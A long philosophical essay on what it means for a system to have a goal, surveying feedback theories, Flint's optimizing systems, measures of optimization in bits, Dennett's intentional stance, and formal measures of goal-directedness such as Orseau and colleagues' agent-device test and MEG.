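Rosenblueth and colleagues explain purposeful behaviour by negative feedback, in which a device corrects itself using the gap between its present state and the goal. Suppose a torpedo is pointing 10 degrees away from its target ship. If each correction removes half the error, the error falls to 5 degrees, then 2.5, and so on toward zero. If each correction is two and a half times the error, the torpedo swings 15 degrees too far the other way, then 22.5 degrees too far back, then almost 34. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

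Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow concede that their definition of purposeful behavior is "relatively vague" because it depends on what we may interpret as a goal, but they keep it because they find the concept useful. The definition also leaves the goal itself somewhat vague, since the "definite correlation" it requires with a ship, for example, could be a hit amidships or a scrape along the stern.

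The philosopher Ernest Nagel developed a similar view that doesn't depend on any particular mechanism. In his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, Patrick Suppes explains that Nagel considered two alternatives. One models all goals on human purposes, which fits badly with plants and protozoa. The other looks for an internal program, but we attribute goals to animals without being able to inspect any program. Nagel preferred what he called the system-property view, which Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, sets out in terms of two properties:

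- Plasticity: the system reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes.
- Persistence: when a disturbance within a certain range would otherwise prevent the outcome, the system makes changes that compensate for it.

A falcon hunting a vole can start anywhere over a field and will change course when the vole does. The human body can likewise bring its temperature back to about 37°C from above or below and adjust when conditions change, which shows that a goal can be a state to maintain as well as a place to reach.

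In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued that people lack the information and computing power to find the best option. Instead, they sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and stop searching when they find a satisfactory one. He later called this satisficing. Someone selling a house might decide to take the first offer of at least £300,000. If several such offers arrive in the first week, she may raise her price, and if nobody offers that much by the autumn, she may lower it. So a satisficer's target set, here the offers the seller would accept, can change while she is pursuing it.

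Simon's seller has her own standard, but according to the field theory of the biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock, guidance always comes from something larger that surrounds the thing guided. Babcock and McShea's main example in *Agency as Internal Control* is a dung beetle that rolls its ball away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal it, and keeps to its line over stones and through grass. The beetle needs its nerves and muscles to do this, but they don't contain the information about which way is "away". That comes from the pattern of polarized light in the sky. When researchers blocked beetles' view of it with small shields, the beetles couldn't find their way. Babcock and McShea describe the beetle's goal simply as "away from the dung pile". A great many places fit that description, and probably nothing about the beetle or the sky settles exactly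 how far away is far enough.

### Flint's conditions

The most explicit version of the view in AI safety comes from Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*. He defines an optimizing system by three conditions:

1. There is a target set of configurations, and the system tends to evolve toward one of them.
2. It does so from any configuration in a larger set, the basin of attraction.
3. If something disturbs the system along the way, it still tends toward the same target set.

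The term "basin of attraction" comes from mathematics. The Santa Fe Institute's *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?* (2021) defines it as the set of starting points that lead to the same final state. Flint expects the target set to be small compared with the basin. A system doesn't have to recover from every disturbance. A self-driving car can still reach its destination if somebody moves it to another part of the road, but not if they scramble the code in its computer.

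His first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It starts with a guess *x* and moves it downhill on (*x*² − 2)², which is lowest when *x*² is 2. If the first guess is 1 and the step size is 0.05, the next guesses are about 1.2, 1.33 and 1.39, approaching 1.414. If you overwrite the guess with 2 while the program runs, the next step brings it back to 1.2 and it continues toward 1.414 as before. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if you changed a variable while they were running.

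Flint takes the basin to include every number the computer can store, which isn't quite right. A first guess of −1 leads to −1.414, a guess of 0 stays where it is because the slope there is zero, and a very large guess overshoots by more at each step. If the target set contains only 1.414, none of these guesses are in the basin. Adding −1.414 to the target set would bring −1 into the basin, but 0 and the very large guesses would still be outside it. How we describe the target set depends partly on which starting points we have in mind.

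In his other examples, builders with a blueprint on a closed site rebuild a wall that somebody knocks down, and a tree that loses a branch keeps growing toward its full size, though its final shape will be different. Losing the branch changes which member of the target set the tree reaches, but not its tendency to reach one. Billiard balls bouncing around a table don't meet the conditions, because if you move one, they come to rest somewhere else. A satellite doesn't either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

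### Measuring a target in bits

The conditions don't measure how demanding a goal is, but an older method does. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, counts the outcomes that rank at least as high in the system's preferences as the one achieved, and divides by the total number of possible outcomes. The smaller the fraction, the more impressive the result. The score in bits is the base-two logarithm of one over that fraction, so each halving of the fraction adds one bit.

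Take a maze with 1,024 squares, and suppose that an aimless mouse would be equally likely to stop in any of them. If all the squares in the target set are equally good and all the others equally bad, a mouse that stops in the target set gets these scores:

| Squares in the target set | Fraction of the maze | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| 8 | 1/128 | 7 |
| 16 | 1/64 | 6 |
| 512 | 1/2 | 1 |
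| 1,024 | 1 | 0 |

A mouse whose target is the whole maze gets no bits, as we should expect, because it can't fail.

Now suppose that the mouse's goal is to stop near the cheese. Eight squares are definitely near it, at most sixteen could count as near, and nothing settles where the boundary falls between these limits. Wherever we draw it, a mouse that stops in one of the eight scores between 6 and 7 bits. A target of eleven squares, for example, gives about 6.5. The mouse has hit a small target on every version of its goal, although no version is settled as the right one. The choice of version changes the score by at most one bit, which matters little when the score is at least six.

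The mouse's score depends on where it stops and where the target's edge lies. If it stops in a square that belongs only to the widest version of the target, it scores 6 bits on that version and 0 on all the others, because a set treats everything outside it as equally bad. If the edge could lie anywhere from one square to the whole maze, stopping right at the cheese could score anything from 10 bits to 0, and it would be unsettled whether the mouse had achieved anything.

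A single good result could also be luck. An aimless mouse has a 1 in 64 chance of stopping in one of the sixteen squares. But if we start a mouse from three different places and it stops in one of those squares every time, the chance of an aimless mouse doing as well is 1 in 262,144. The score applies to outcomes, so we need repeated trials, or some knowledge of how the mouse works, to show that it tends to reach those squares.

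The measure also relies on a baseline and a preference ordering, which somebody has to supply. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes the baseline as a default distribution, which we can interpret as what we expect to happen if nobody acts. If the floor slopes so that a sleeping mouse slides into the cheese corner half the time, finding a mouse there is worth only 1 bit. To illustrate the role of the preference ordering, Yudkowsky imagines flipping a coin thirty times and getting a random-looking string. Any particular string has a chance of about one in a billion, so if a mind had wanted exactly that one, this would be 30 bits of success. He says we should suppose there is such a mind only if doing so shortens our description of what happens, including what happens next.

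A commenter on his essay raised a subtler problem. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. Then a result of 10 bits is evidence that no optimizer was at work, even though it would be unlikely to happen by chance. So the score measures how small the target was, once we have specified the target, but a high score doesn't prove that something has a goal.

### A sharp set is a precise objective

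Someone who holds that every goal is a precise objective can accept all of this. They can assign 1 to every outcome inside the target set and 0 to every outcome outside it, which gives a utility function that determines whether each possible outcome achieves the goal. Simon himself suggested simplifying a person's payoffs to these two values. If the house seller's price is firm, an offer of £300,000 is satisfactory and an offer of £299,999 isn't. Her goal is general, like Harry's wish to meet any senator, but it is determinate.

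Simon's seller can have a determinate objective without maximizing it. Suppose she has a 90% chance of getting £300,000 if she advertises in the local paper, and a 99% chance if she also repaints the house. An agent that maximized her 1-or-0 function would repaint, since the function doesn't count the effort, but the seller may think 90% is good enough. This difference in how hard she pursues the objective may matter a good deal for how an AI system behaves, but it doesn't make the objective any less determinate. Premise 1 of the three-line argument requires only that the objective be determinate.

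The view of goals as sets therefore differs from the precise-objective view only where the edge of the set is unsettled. We can handle such cases by applying Flint's conditions to every version of the set. However we draw the line around "near the cheese", the mouse tends to stop inside it from starting points all over the maze, and it finds another way round if we block a corridor. By Fine's rule, it is then settled that the mouse has a target set, but not which set it is. This seems right to me only if we add Fine's rule or something like it, because Flint's definition refers to a single target set and doesn't explain how a system could have a blurred one.

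A goal can also be unsettled because more than one set of outcomes meets Flint's conditions, and this is harder to avoid. A mouse that reliably stops in one of eight squares also reliably stops within any larger area that contains them, such as the surrounding hundred squares. Defining the goal as the smallest set the mouse tends to reach doesn't always settle the matter. Suppose the mouse stops within the eight squares 90% of the time and within a surrounding sixteen 99% of the time. Which set is the smallest then depends on how reliable a tendency has to be, and no fact about the mouse settles that. Even a mouse whose behaviour we could predict perfectly might therefore have no single smallest target set.

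Some goals don't fit a set of acceptable outcomes. Flint notes that someone trying to make money has a target with no upper bound, only a continuous gradient. A utility function describes her goal better than a set does, and if she is also unsure how to weigh money against leisure, several utility functions would describe it even better.

### A ball and a bottle cap

A common complaint is that the view is too broad. A ball in a valley meets all of Flint's conditions, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley and still gets there if you push it on the way down. Yet the ball doesn't seem to want anything or be trying to do anything.

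Flint accepts the result but treats it as a matter of degree. If you put a barrier across the slope, the ball will stop against it, whereas a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over. The system with the robot recovers from many more disturbances, and many other systems fall in between. Babcock and McShea go a little further and count a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it toward an end. Their view oddly implies that a swimmer caught in a rip current is goal-directed away from the shore while she struggles to get back to it. They reply that she isn't moving out to sea as an agent, since the main source of guidance is outside her.

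Rosenblueth and colleagues would probably exclude the ball, because they require the object to supply its own energy. But in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Suppes quotes Nagel's remark that before Newton even falling bodies and rising smoke counted as goal-directed. Nagel thought it an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis, and suggested that the same system might count as either, depending on one's perspective and assumptions.

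If goal-directedness includes adjusting when the route changes, the ball has very little of it, since it can't get around a barrier. Yet its target, the lowest point of the valley, is about as exact as a target could be. The mouse has a much better claim to be pursuing something, even though its target is imprecise.

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan argues against definitions on which a system optimizes something to the extent that there is much more of it than there would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. A bottle cap would then count as optimizing for water staying in the bottle, since the water would spill or evaporate without it. Filan credits this example largely to Abram Demski. He adds that his liver would count as optimizing his bank balance, since he couldn't earn money without it.

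Flint answers the first case by saying that the cap has no larger basin. The water starts in the bottle and stays there, but if you move a drop outside, it doesn't go back in. This seems correct, although a similar case does meet the conditions. If you shake a sealed bottle, the water settles at the bottom again, so the bottle and its water are an optimizing system of the same weak kind as the ball. A commenter on Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on. The commenter thought it would be a genuine optimizer because it would stay on in a far wider range of circumstances, including when people were trying to remove it.

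In the liver example, Flint says that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that there may be no answer to which part does the optimizing, just as we don't ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. Filan wants a definition that would let us tell whether a program optimizes by reading its code, before running it. Flint's conditions don't provide that, because they concern what the system would do.

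Filan later raised the opposite problem for the same definitions in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The paper borrows a type of case from the debate about moral responsibility, in which somebody acts on her own but couldn't have done otherwise. For example, a gardener might keep a lawn short while a second gardener stands ready to take over if she stops. The lawn would be just as short without the first gardener, but she is plainly working to keep it short. Flint's conditions easily handle the garden as a whole, but they don't identify which gardener has the goal.

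### A goal that never exists

The hardest case for target sets is a target that is never reached. As Tugby reports, the philosopher Israel Scheffler (1963) described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. We would say the cat is trying to catch a mouse, but there may be no mouse in the house, and then the target set can't be reached from the present situation. In Flint's terms, the house is outside the basin of attraction. He says that an optimizing system pushed beyond the edge of its basin "dies", which seems wrong for a cat that is still waiting at the hole. The torpedo that swings further and further from its target ship, never reaching it, raises a similar problem.

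Scheffler also asked what makes a mouse the cat's target, since a cat that crouches while nothing happens could equally well be trying to catch a bird.

The obvious reply is that if a mouse came out, the cat would chase it, and would keep chasing it if it ran under the sofa. We can add possible situations involving mice to the cat's basin, and say that the cat has the goal because of what would happen in them. Tugby thinks this is the best option for explaining goals purely in terms of behaviour, but he doubts that it works. He compares it to attempts to explain dispositions, such as fragility, by what would happen to a thing under certain conditions. Philosophers have found three sorts of counterexample to those attempts, and he finds a version of each for goals.

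In the first sort of case, the test removes the thing we are testing for. C. B. Martin imagined a machine that cuts the power to a live wire the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live, but no current would flow if you touched it. Similarly, the cat's owner might produce salmon as soon as a mouse appeared, and the cat would forget the mouse, though it had been waiting for one all along. To repair the test for dispositions, David Lewis suggested asking what would happen if the thing kept the relevant inner properties for long enough. For the cat, we would ask what it would do if its psychology stayed the same.

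This doesn't help if the interference comes from outside. A pile of uranium above a certain mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods prevent the reaction without changing the uranium. Similarly, a hawk might only ever wound its prey because they cast confusing shadows, but it would still be trying to kill them.

The third sort is the reverse. Lewis described a Styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but would break if you struck it, because someone nearby hates the noise it makes when struck and would tear it apart. Similarly, the cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it isn't crouching there to get cream.

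We could add the condition that nothing gets in the way, but then we need to say what counts as getting in the way. We can't list every possible obstacle. And if we define an obstacle as whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, we have said only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which is true of any cat and even of objects that have no goals.

Tugby suggests that we reverse the explanation. A glass breaks when struck because it is fragile, and on the view he favours, its fragility is a real property, or "power", and not just a summary of such facts. A goal might likewise be a power of a complex system, one with plasticity and persistence. The cat would then chase the mouse because it has the goal, and it would have the goal even if no mouse ever came. This explains how a goal can exist without being achieved, but perhaps too easily, since it doesn't explain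 what makes the cat's state point at mice. Tugby admits that it is also unclear whether the account covers goals that are impossible to achieve.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose, more modestly, that something has a disposition if it would behave in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of cases. The cat would then have to catch the mouse, or at least go after it, in enough of the situations where one appears. The salmon and the shadows are not a problem as long as they are rare. Tugby notes that this proposal has its own problems, including a suspicion that it too is trivial. But it is close to what Flint seems to mean by a tendency, and "suitable" is vague in about the way we would expect.

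Tugby also describes powers as directed toward a determinate type of outcome. I doubt this means that goals, if they are powers, need a precise objective, at least if fragility is our model. A china plate is fragile, even though there is no fact about whether a hairline crack would count as breaking it. The cat would pounce in the same way on a mouse, a vole or a young rat, so there may likewise be no fact about whether its goal is a mouse or any small animal that comes out. Still, the cat isn't waiting for cream, since crouching at a hole is no way to get it, and if nothing comes out by morning, it has failed either way.

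## Goals as attributions made from an observer's stance

You can predict what a cat at a mousehole will do next by supposing that it wants to catch a mouse and thinks one may come out, which is much easier than working from the state of its nerves and muscles. You will expect it to keep still, ignore the radio and pounce if anything small appears, and you will usually be right. On one influential view, being predictable in this way is all it takes for the cat to have the goal.

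The view that goals are attributions made by an observer should appeal to anyone who thinks goals can be unsettled, since it doesn't require a precise objective inside the agent. But it may be too permissive, because an ingenious observer can find a goal that fits almost any behaviour.

### Predicting with beliefs and desires

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting the intentional stance. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares it with two other strategies. From the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that a thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether it contains gears or silicon chips. If someone has pumped the clock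 full of liquid helium, we should return to the physical stance, because the clock may no longer work as designed.

From the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. We start by assuming it is perfectly rational and lower our expectations where we have to.

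Dennett thinks that predicting behavior by attributing beliefs and goals works on people almost all the time, on most mammals most of the time, and to some extent on clams and thermostats. He extends it to plants: someone who lives where spring storms come late can choose apple trees by thinking of some varieties as cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once described lightning to him in the same way, as always wanting the best way to ground but capable of being tricked into taking the second best.

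Daniel Dennett concludes that anything has beliefs in the fullest sense if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in abundance by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Abundance matters because attributing a desire to lightning predicts where the current will go and not much else, whereas attributing to a writer the desire to publish a book predicts how she spends her mornings, what letters she sends and what she argues about with her editor.

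Dennett also thinks that language makes our desires look more exact than they are, whereas Chappell suspects that vague descriptions stand for exact desires. To get lunch you have to order something, so you ask for a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of white Burgundy, though plenty of other lunches would have suited you. If you ask for baked beans, you could reasonably object if the waiter asked how many. Once you declare a desire, however, you acquire an interest in getting exactly what you declared. The same is true of the writer if she signs a contract for 90,000 words, though she may have had no preference for 90,000 over 85,000 until she signed.

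### Patterns and fictions

Some of Dennett's remarks encourage the view that goals are useful fictions. *Intentional Systems* (1971) holds that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, makes the same claim about whether a system "is" an agent.

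Whether a strategy succeeds doesn't depend on what anybody thinks of it. Astrology, like the intentional stance, is a strategy for predicting people. If it worked on some of them, Dennett says, we could call them astrological systems, but as far as we know there are none. The intentional stance works on people and astrology doesn't, and this is a fact about people.

Dennett also imagines Martians who can predict everything humans do by calculating the motion of every particle, without attributing beliefs to us. *The intentional stance*, a set of university notes on Dennett, reports his view that they would still be missing something "perfectly objective", so our beliefs don't exist only for less clever observers. Human behaviour contains patterns that an observer can describe only by talking about what people want and think. A Martian who followed only the particles could predict that two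 people would arrive at the same restaurant at eight, but not see that this was another case of people keeping an appointment.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) says more about when a pattern is real. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract points and not bits of matter. We could define any number of abstract points, such as his example of the centre of the smallest sphere that fits around all the socks he has ever lost. Centres of gravity deserve to be taken more seriously than points like that because they help us describe real forces.

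To make this more exact, he considers pictures of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. Transmitting the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Transmitting the rule takes far fewer, even if we also have to list a few printing mistakes. Each mistake could be in any of 900 places, so listing it takes about 10 bits, and nine mistakes add about 90. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code still needs only about 730 bits to identify them. If each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, the rule saves nothing and the bars have disappeared.

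On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, even if nobody can come up with it. So a cat can have a goal while nobody is watching. The goal is real if "it does whatever it thinks will catch a mouse", plus a list of exceptions, describes the cat's night more briefly than a list of its movements. Yudkowsky's advice about when to suppose that a mind is at work, mentioned in the discussion of measuring goals in bits, is very similar.

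More than one description can pass this test. One observer might describe a smudged picture as five bars with many mistakes, and another might give a more complicated rule with fewer mistakes. If both descriptions are shorter than 900 bits, both patterns are real. Similarly, two observers might attribute different goals to a system and predict it equally well. Dennett held that if two such interpretations fitted everything the system ever did, no deeper fact would decide between them, though he thought this very unlikely. The system would then have a goal, but there would be no fact about which of the two it was. The strong reading of premise 1 rules out this combination.

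He places himself between philosophers who think that beliefs must be structures in the brain and Richard Rorty, who, he says, thinks the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. This middle position may not be stable. McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, argues that no available criterion separates patterns that correspond to structures in the world from those that don't, so if any pattern is real, all of them are. The same worry applies to goals, where it can be stated precisely.

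### A goal for any behaviour

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) express some of Dennett's ideas mathematically. They imagine a theorist studying a robot that somebody else built for a purpose the theorist may not know. The theorist knows how the robot would respond to any series of inputs, and wants to work out whether it behaves as if it were trying to achieve something.

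The theorist describes an environment that the robot might believe it is in. At each step in this environment, a success signal may go off, and the robot doesn't necessarily know when it does. The robot behaves like an ideally rational agent in that environment if no other behavior would make the signal more likely to go off at least once. The environment represents what the theorist takes the robot to believe, so it needn't resemble the robot's real surroundings.

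An attribution includes both a goal and a set of beliefs, because the same behavior can fit different goals when paired with different beliefs. If a mouse turns left, it may want cheese and believe that the cheese is on the left, or it may want to avoid cheese and believe that the cheese is on the right. We can infer its goal from the turn only if we know its beliefs, and vice versa.

Many attributions generally fit the same behaviour. They can be completely different from one another, unlike the utility functions in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which differ only in scale. McGregor and colleagues count this as an advantage, because they think we can choose how to apply the intentional stance as well as whether to apply it.

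Their most troubling result is that any deterministic behaviour, meaning behaviour that involves no chance, is uniquely the best for some combination of goal and environment. The proof needs only an environment in which any departure from that behaviour makes success impossible. The mouse that always goes left, right, left runs into the wall if somebody blocks its corridor. We said that it had only a habit, but we can also say that it wants cheese and believes that it will lose the cheese for ever if it does anything else. Given that belief, running into the wall is the only sensible thing to do.

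Behaviour that involves chance can't be uniquely best in this sense. If a mouse tosses a coin to choose between left and right, its chance of success is the average of its chances on the left and on the right. So if no behaviour is better than tossing the coin, always going left and always going right must be just as good. An observer can still attribute a trivial goal to the mouse, such as one it will achieve whatever it does.

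If we can attribute a goal to a stone by saying that it believes any movement would be disastrous, then saying that something has a goal isn't informative, and the view risks being empty. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) say that their work calls into question whether we can in principle tell agents from non-agents by finding a task that their behaviour is best for.

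Requiring attributions to remain consistent as the system is watched for longer doesn't exclude the stone's absurd belief. If an attribution fits a system now, a suitably updated version of it will provably fit after the next step, and the stone's belief can be updated in this way too. The update is nearly the ordinary one for revising beliefs on new evidence, but it also assumes that the system hasn't succeeded yet. Suppose that the robot only needs to succeed once, and that after one step there is a 90% chance it already has. If it has, action A would bring a second success, but if it hasn't, only action B would bring a first. The robot can't tell which situation it is in, but it should choose B because it doesn't need a second success.

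McGregor and colleagues suspect that it will rarely if ever be fruitful to explain a real agent by saying that it believes it must act exactly as it does. But they say that their framework has no way yet to rank attributions as better or worse, and so leaves out a crucial part of Dennett's idea. They think a solution may lie in the limits on what a real agent can remember or compute.

Dennett's pictures suggest another answer. To attribute the strange belief to the mouse, we have to list its turns, because the belief is that it must make exactly those turns. The attribution therefore contains a copy of the behaviour it is meant to explain, like a dot-by-dot description of a picture. "It wants the cheese and can smell where it is" doesn't mention any turns, yet it lets us predict the mouse's turns in mazes we haven't built yet. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) develops a related proposal, on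 which a system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can compute the interpretation. If something like this is right, the optimality result shows only that we can't tell which things have goals just by asking whether their behaviour is best for some goal. We also have to ask how much detail about the behaviour the goal attribution leaves out.

### Charging for complicated goals

An older paper turns this into a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask how likely it is, given what a system has done, that it is an agent. A device responds to its inputs by a rule, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn". An agent usually does whatever is best for some goal. They write M_d for the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over possible rules, and M_g for its probability if the system is an agent, averaged over possible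 goals. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, then

P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The averages can be weighted. In the most general version of the proposal, a rule or goal that takes ℓ bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each additional bit halves the weight. Tailor-made goals therefore contribute very little. Suppose that a mouse has made 20 left or right turns. The goal of making exactly those turns predicts all of them perfectly, but it takes about 20 bits to describe, so it contributes about 2^(−20), which is no better than guessing each turn by tossing a coin. If "get the cheese" takes 8 bits and also predicts every turn, it contributes 2^(−8), or about 4,000 times as much.

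Their examples compare explaining a system by a rule with explaining it by a goal. A falling stone is easier to predict by Newton's laws than by supposing that it wants to reach the ground, since we would still have to explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule for switching on the heating is about as simple as the goal of keeping the room warm. The network that chooses moves for the go program AlphaGo can play well by reacting to the board without looking ahead. But the goal of winning at go is easier to describe than the network's rule, which would require a long list of numbers.

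To test the method, Orseau and colleagues steered a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon. These were weighted equally, so the experiments didn't test the preference for simpler goals. The possible devices chose a direction based on their last move and what was in front of them. The scores below are negative logarithms of probability, so a lower score means a better prediction.

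| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with a probability of 0.92 |

The triangle's inefficient trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than its direct trip to the magenta one. The difference between the two scores is 11.5 for the blue balloon and 6.9 for the magenta one. Because the blue balloon was hard to reach, even an inefficient route to it is difficult to explain without supposing that the triangle was trying to get there.

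In another test, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then turned towards the green one. No fixed goal explains this well, and an agent with a fixed goal scored 92.1, worse than a device's 64.5. Orseau and colleagues therefore allowed the agent to change goals, with a probability that falls over time, and its score improved to 30.3. So a system can count clearly as an agent even though no single goal explains its whole path. The law student who ended up wanting to defend tenants would count as an agent for the same reason.

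For a good part of that path, between steps 3 and 19, the method also couldn't tell which of three balloons the triangle was after, though it had more or less ruled out the fourth, the magenta one. The reported probability of agency is only for the whole path, but the formula shows how, as with the raffle, we could be confident that there is a goal before being confident of any particular one. Suppose that a partial path has a probability of 0.02 if the goal is the blue balloon, 0.02 if it is the green one, practically none if it is red or magenta, and 0.001 if the triangle is a device. Then M_g is (0.02 + 0.02)/4, or 0.01, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is 0.01/0.011, or 91%, while the blue and green balloons have only about 45% each.

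However, these probabilities describe an observer's uncertainty, which a few more steps would remove. No further steps could distinguish "get cheese" from "get cheese until the year 2100", because no mouse alive today could behave in a way that fits one but not the other. Weighting by simplicity gives "get cheese" more weight because it is shorter, but the lengths depend on the language in which we describe goals, and we choose the language. The extra weight indicates which goal it is more sensible to attribute, but it doesn't seem to reveal a further fact about the mouse.

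The weights cause another problem. If every possible program counts as a device, one device is a program that takes a goal and works out the best action. Any agent can therefore be redescribed as a device for a fixed additional penalty, which limits how strong the evidence for agency can ever be. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. But their formula does not penalise agents for planning time, so everything may now look like an agent, and they suggest doubling the penalty for complicated goals to compensate. They acknowledge that the resulting probability is subjective and depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge. Given enough behaviour, though, two observers with different but reasonable weights should agree about most ordinary cases, such as that a falling stone is a device and a chess player is an agent.

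### Taking the best predictor

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, look for the single goal that best predicts a system's decisions, rather than averaging over goals. They define a system's decisions as goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict them well by assuming they optimise it. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

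Suppose that a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor and that the cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse can tell which, and it goes towards the cheese with a probability of 0.8. The utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for not getting it. To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, MacDermott and colleagues consider a range of models, from a mouse that chooses at random to one that never makes a mistake. Each model is as random as it can be for its level of success, and this is where the words "maximum entropy" come from. In this case, the model's probability of going towards the cheese is

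e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)),

where β measures how consistently it pursues the cheese. At β = 0 the model tosses a coin, and as β grows it approaches perfection. The best prediction of our mouse comes from β = ln 2, or about 0.69, which gives exactly 0.8.

This model's score is the average log probability it gives to the mouse's choices, 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness with respect to cheese. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 (one bit), the maximum for a single choice between two options.

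Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the measure, and it is zero if the system's choices can't affect the outcome. It also gives 0.69 to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, which makes sense because the mouse's avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could give this score a minus sign instead.

If we don't know a system's utility function, we can specify a class of them and measure goal-directedness by the highest score that any member gets. Suppose that cheese and water always appear at the same end of a corridor, and that a mouse always goes there. A utility function for cheese and one for water both score 0.69, so the mouse's score for the whole class is also 0.69. A system can therefore be as goal-directed as the situation allows without its behaviour favouring one goal over another. Putting the cheese and water at opposite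 ends may show which the mouse wants. If it turns out to want whatever was at the end with both, the tie was not due only to our ignorance.

Taking the maximum has a drawback that averaging doesn't. Adding functions to the class can raise the score but never lower it. With a sufficiently rich class, any deterministic system scores the maximum with respect to its own actions, because some function rewards exactly what it does. This is the same problem as the stone's strange belief. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by restricting what the utility function can be about. For example, we can measure a mouse's goal-directedness towards positions in a maze, but not towards its own movements. They note that it wouldn't be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. They also mention the alternative of penalising complicated functions, as Orseau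 and colleagues do.

### How a broad goal can look narrow

MacDermott and colleagues tried their measure in CliffWorld, a grid four squares by ten. A simulated agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between them, and at each step there is a 30% chance that wind blows the agent one square further up than it intended. It gets 10 points on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. They computed one score with respect to this reward and another with respect to the best utility function they could find with a small neural network.

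In the first experiment, the agent made deliberate errors with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. As errors became more common, its score fell, as one would expect, from 2.4 to nearly zero with respect to the reward, and from 26.1 to 0.09 with respect to the best function the network found. The agent that erred one time in ten otherwise did what was best for the reward, yet another function predicted its behavior far better. This is probably because the models in the measure make minor mistakes more often than serious ones, whereas this agent made mistakes regardless of how serious they were. A function that isn't the agent's goal can therefore fit its mistakes better than its real goal does.

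The second experiment extended the goal from one square to two, three and then four, running along the top row and down the end column, with the best policy computed for each goal.

| Squares in the goal | Score with respect to the reward | Score with respect to the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As the goal grew, the score with respect to the reward dropped by about half, though it rose slightly at the last step. An easier goal leaves more ways to do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The score with respect to the best function the search found hardly changed. With one square it was lower than the score for the reward, which shows that the search can miss the best possible function, so its results are only lower bounds.

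The second column stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest part of the goal. A function that rewards only the nearest squares predicts this behaviour as well as the real reward does and allows fewer alternatives, so it gets more credit.

Suppose a passenger gets into a carriage with eight free seats, four of them by a window. She wants a window seat and doesn't mind which, so every day she takes the nearest, seat 3. A goal's score measures, on a log scale, how much better its best model predicts her choice than random guessing, which gives each seat a probability of 1/8. The best model for "any window seat" gives each of the four window seats a probability of 1/4, so the score is ln 2, or 0.69. The best model for "seat 3" gives seat 3 a probability of 1, so the score is ln 8, or 2.08. The higher score makes it look as if she wants seat 3 in particular, although she would be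 just as happy in any of the other three window seats.

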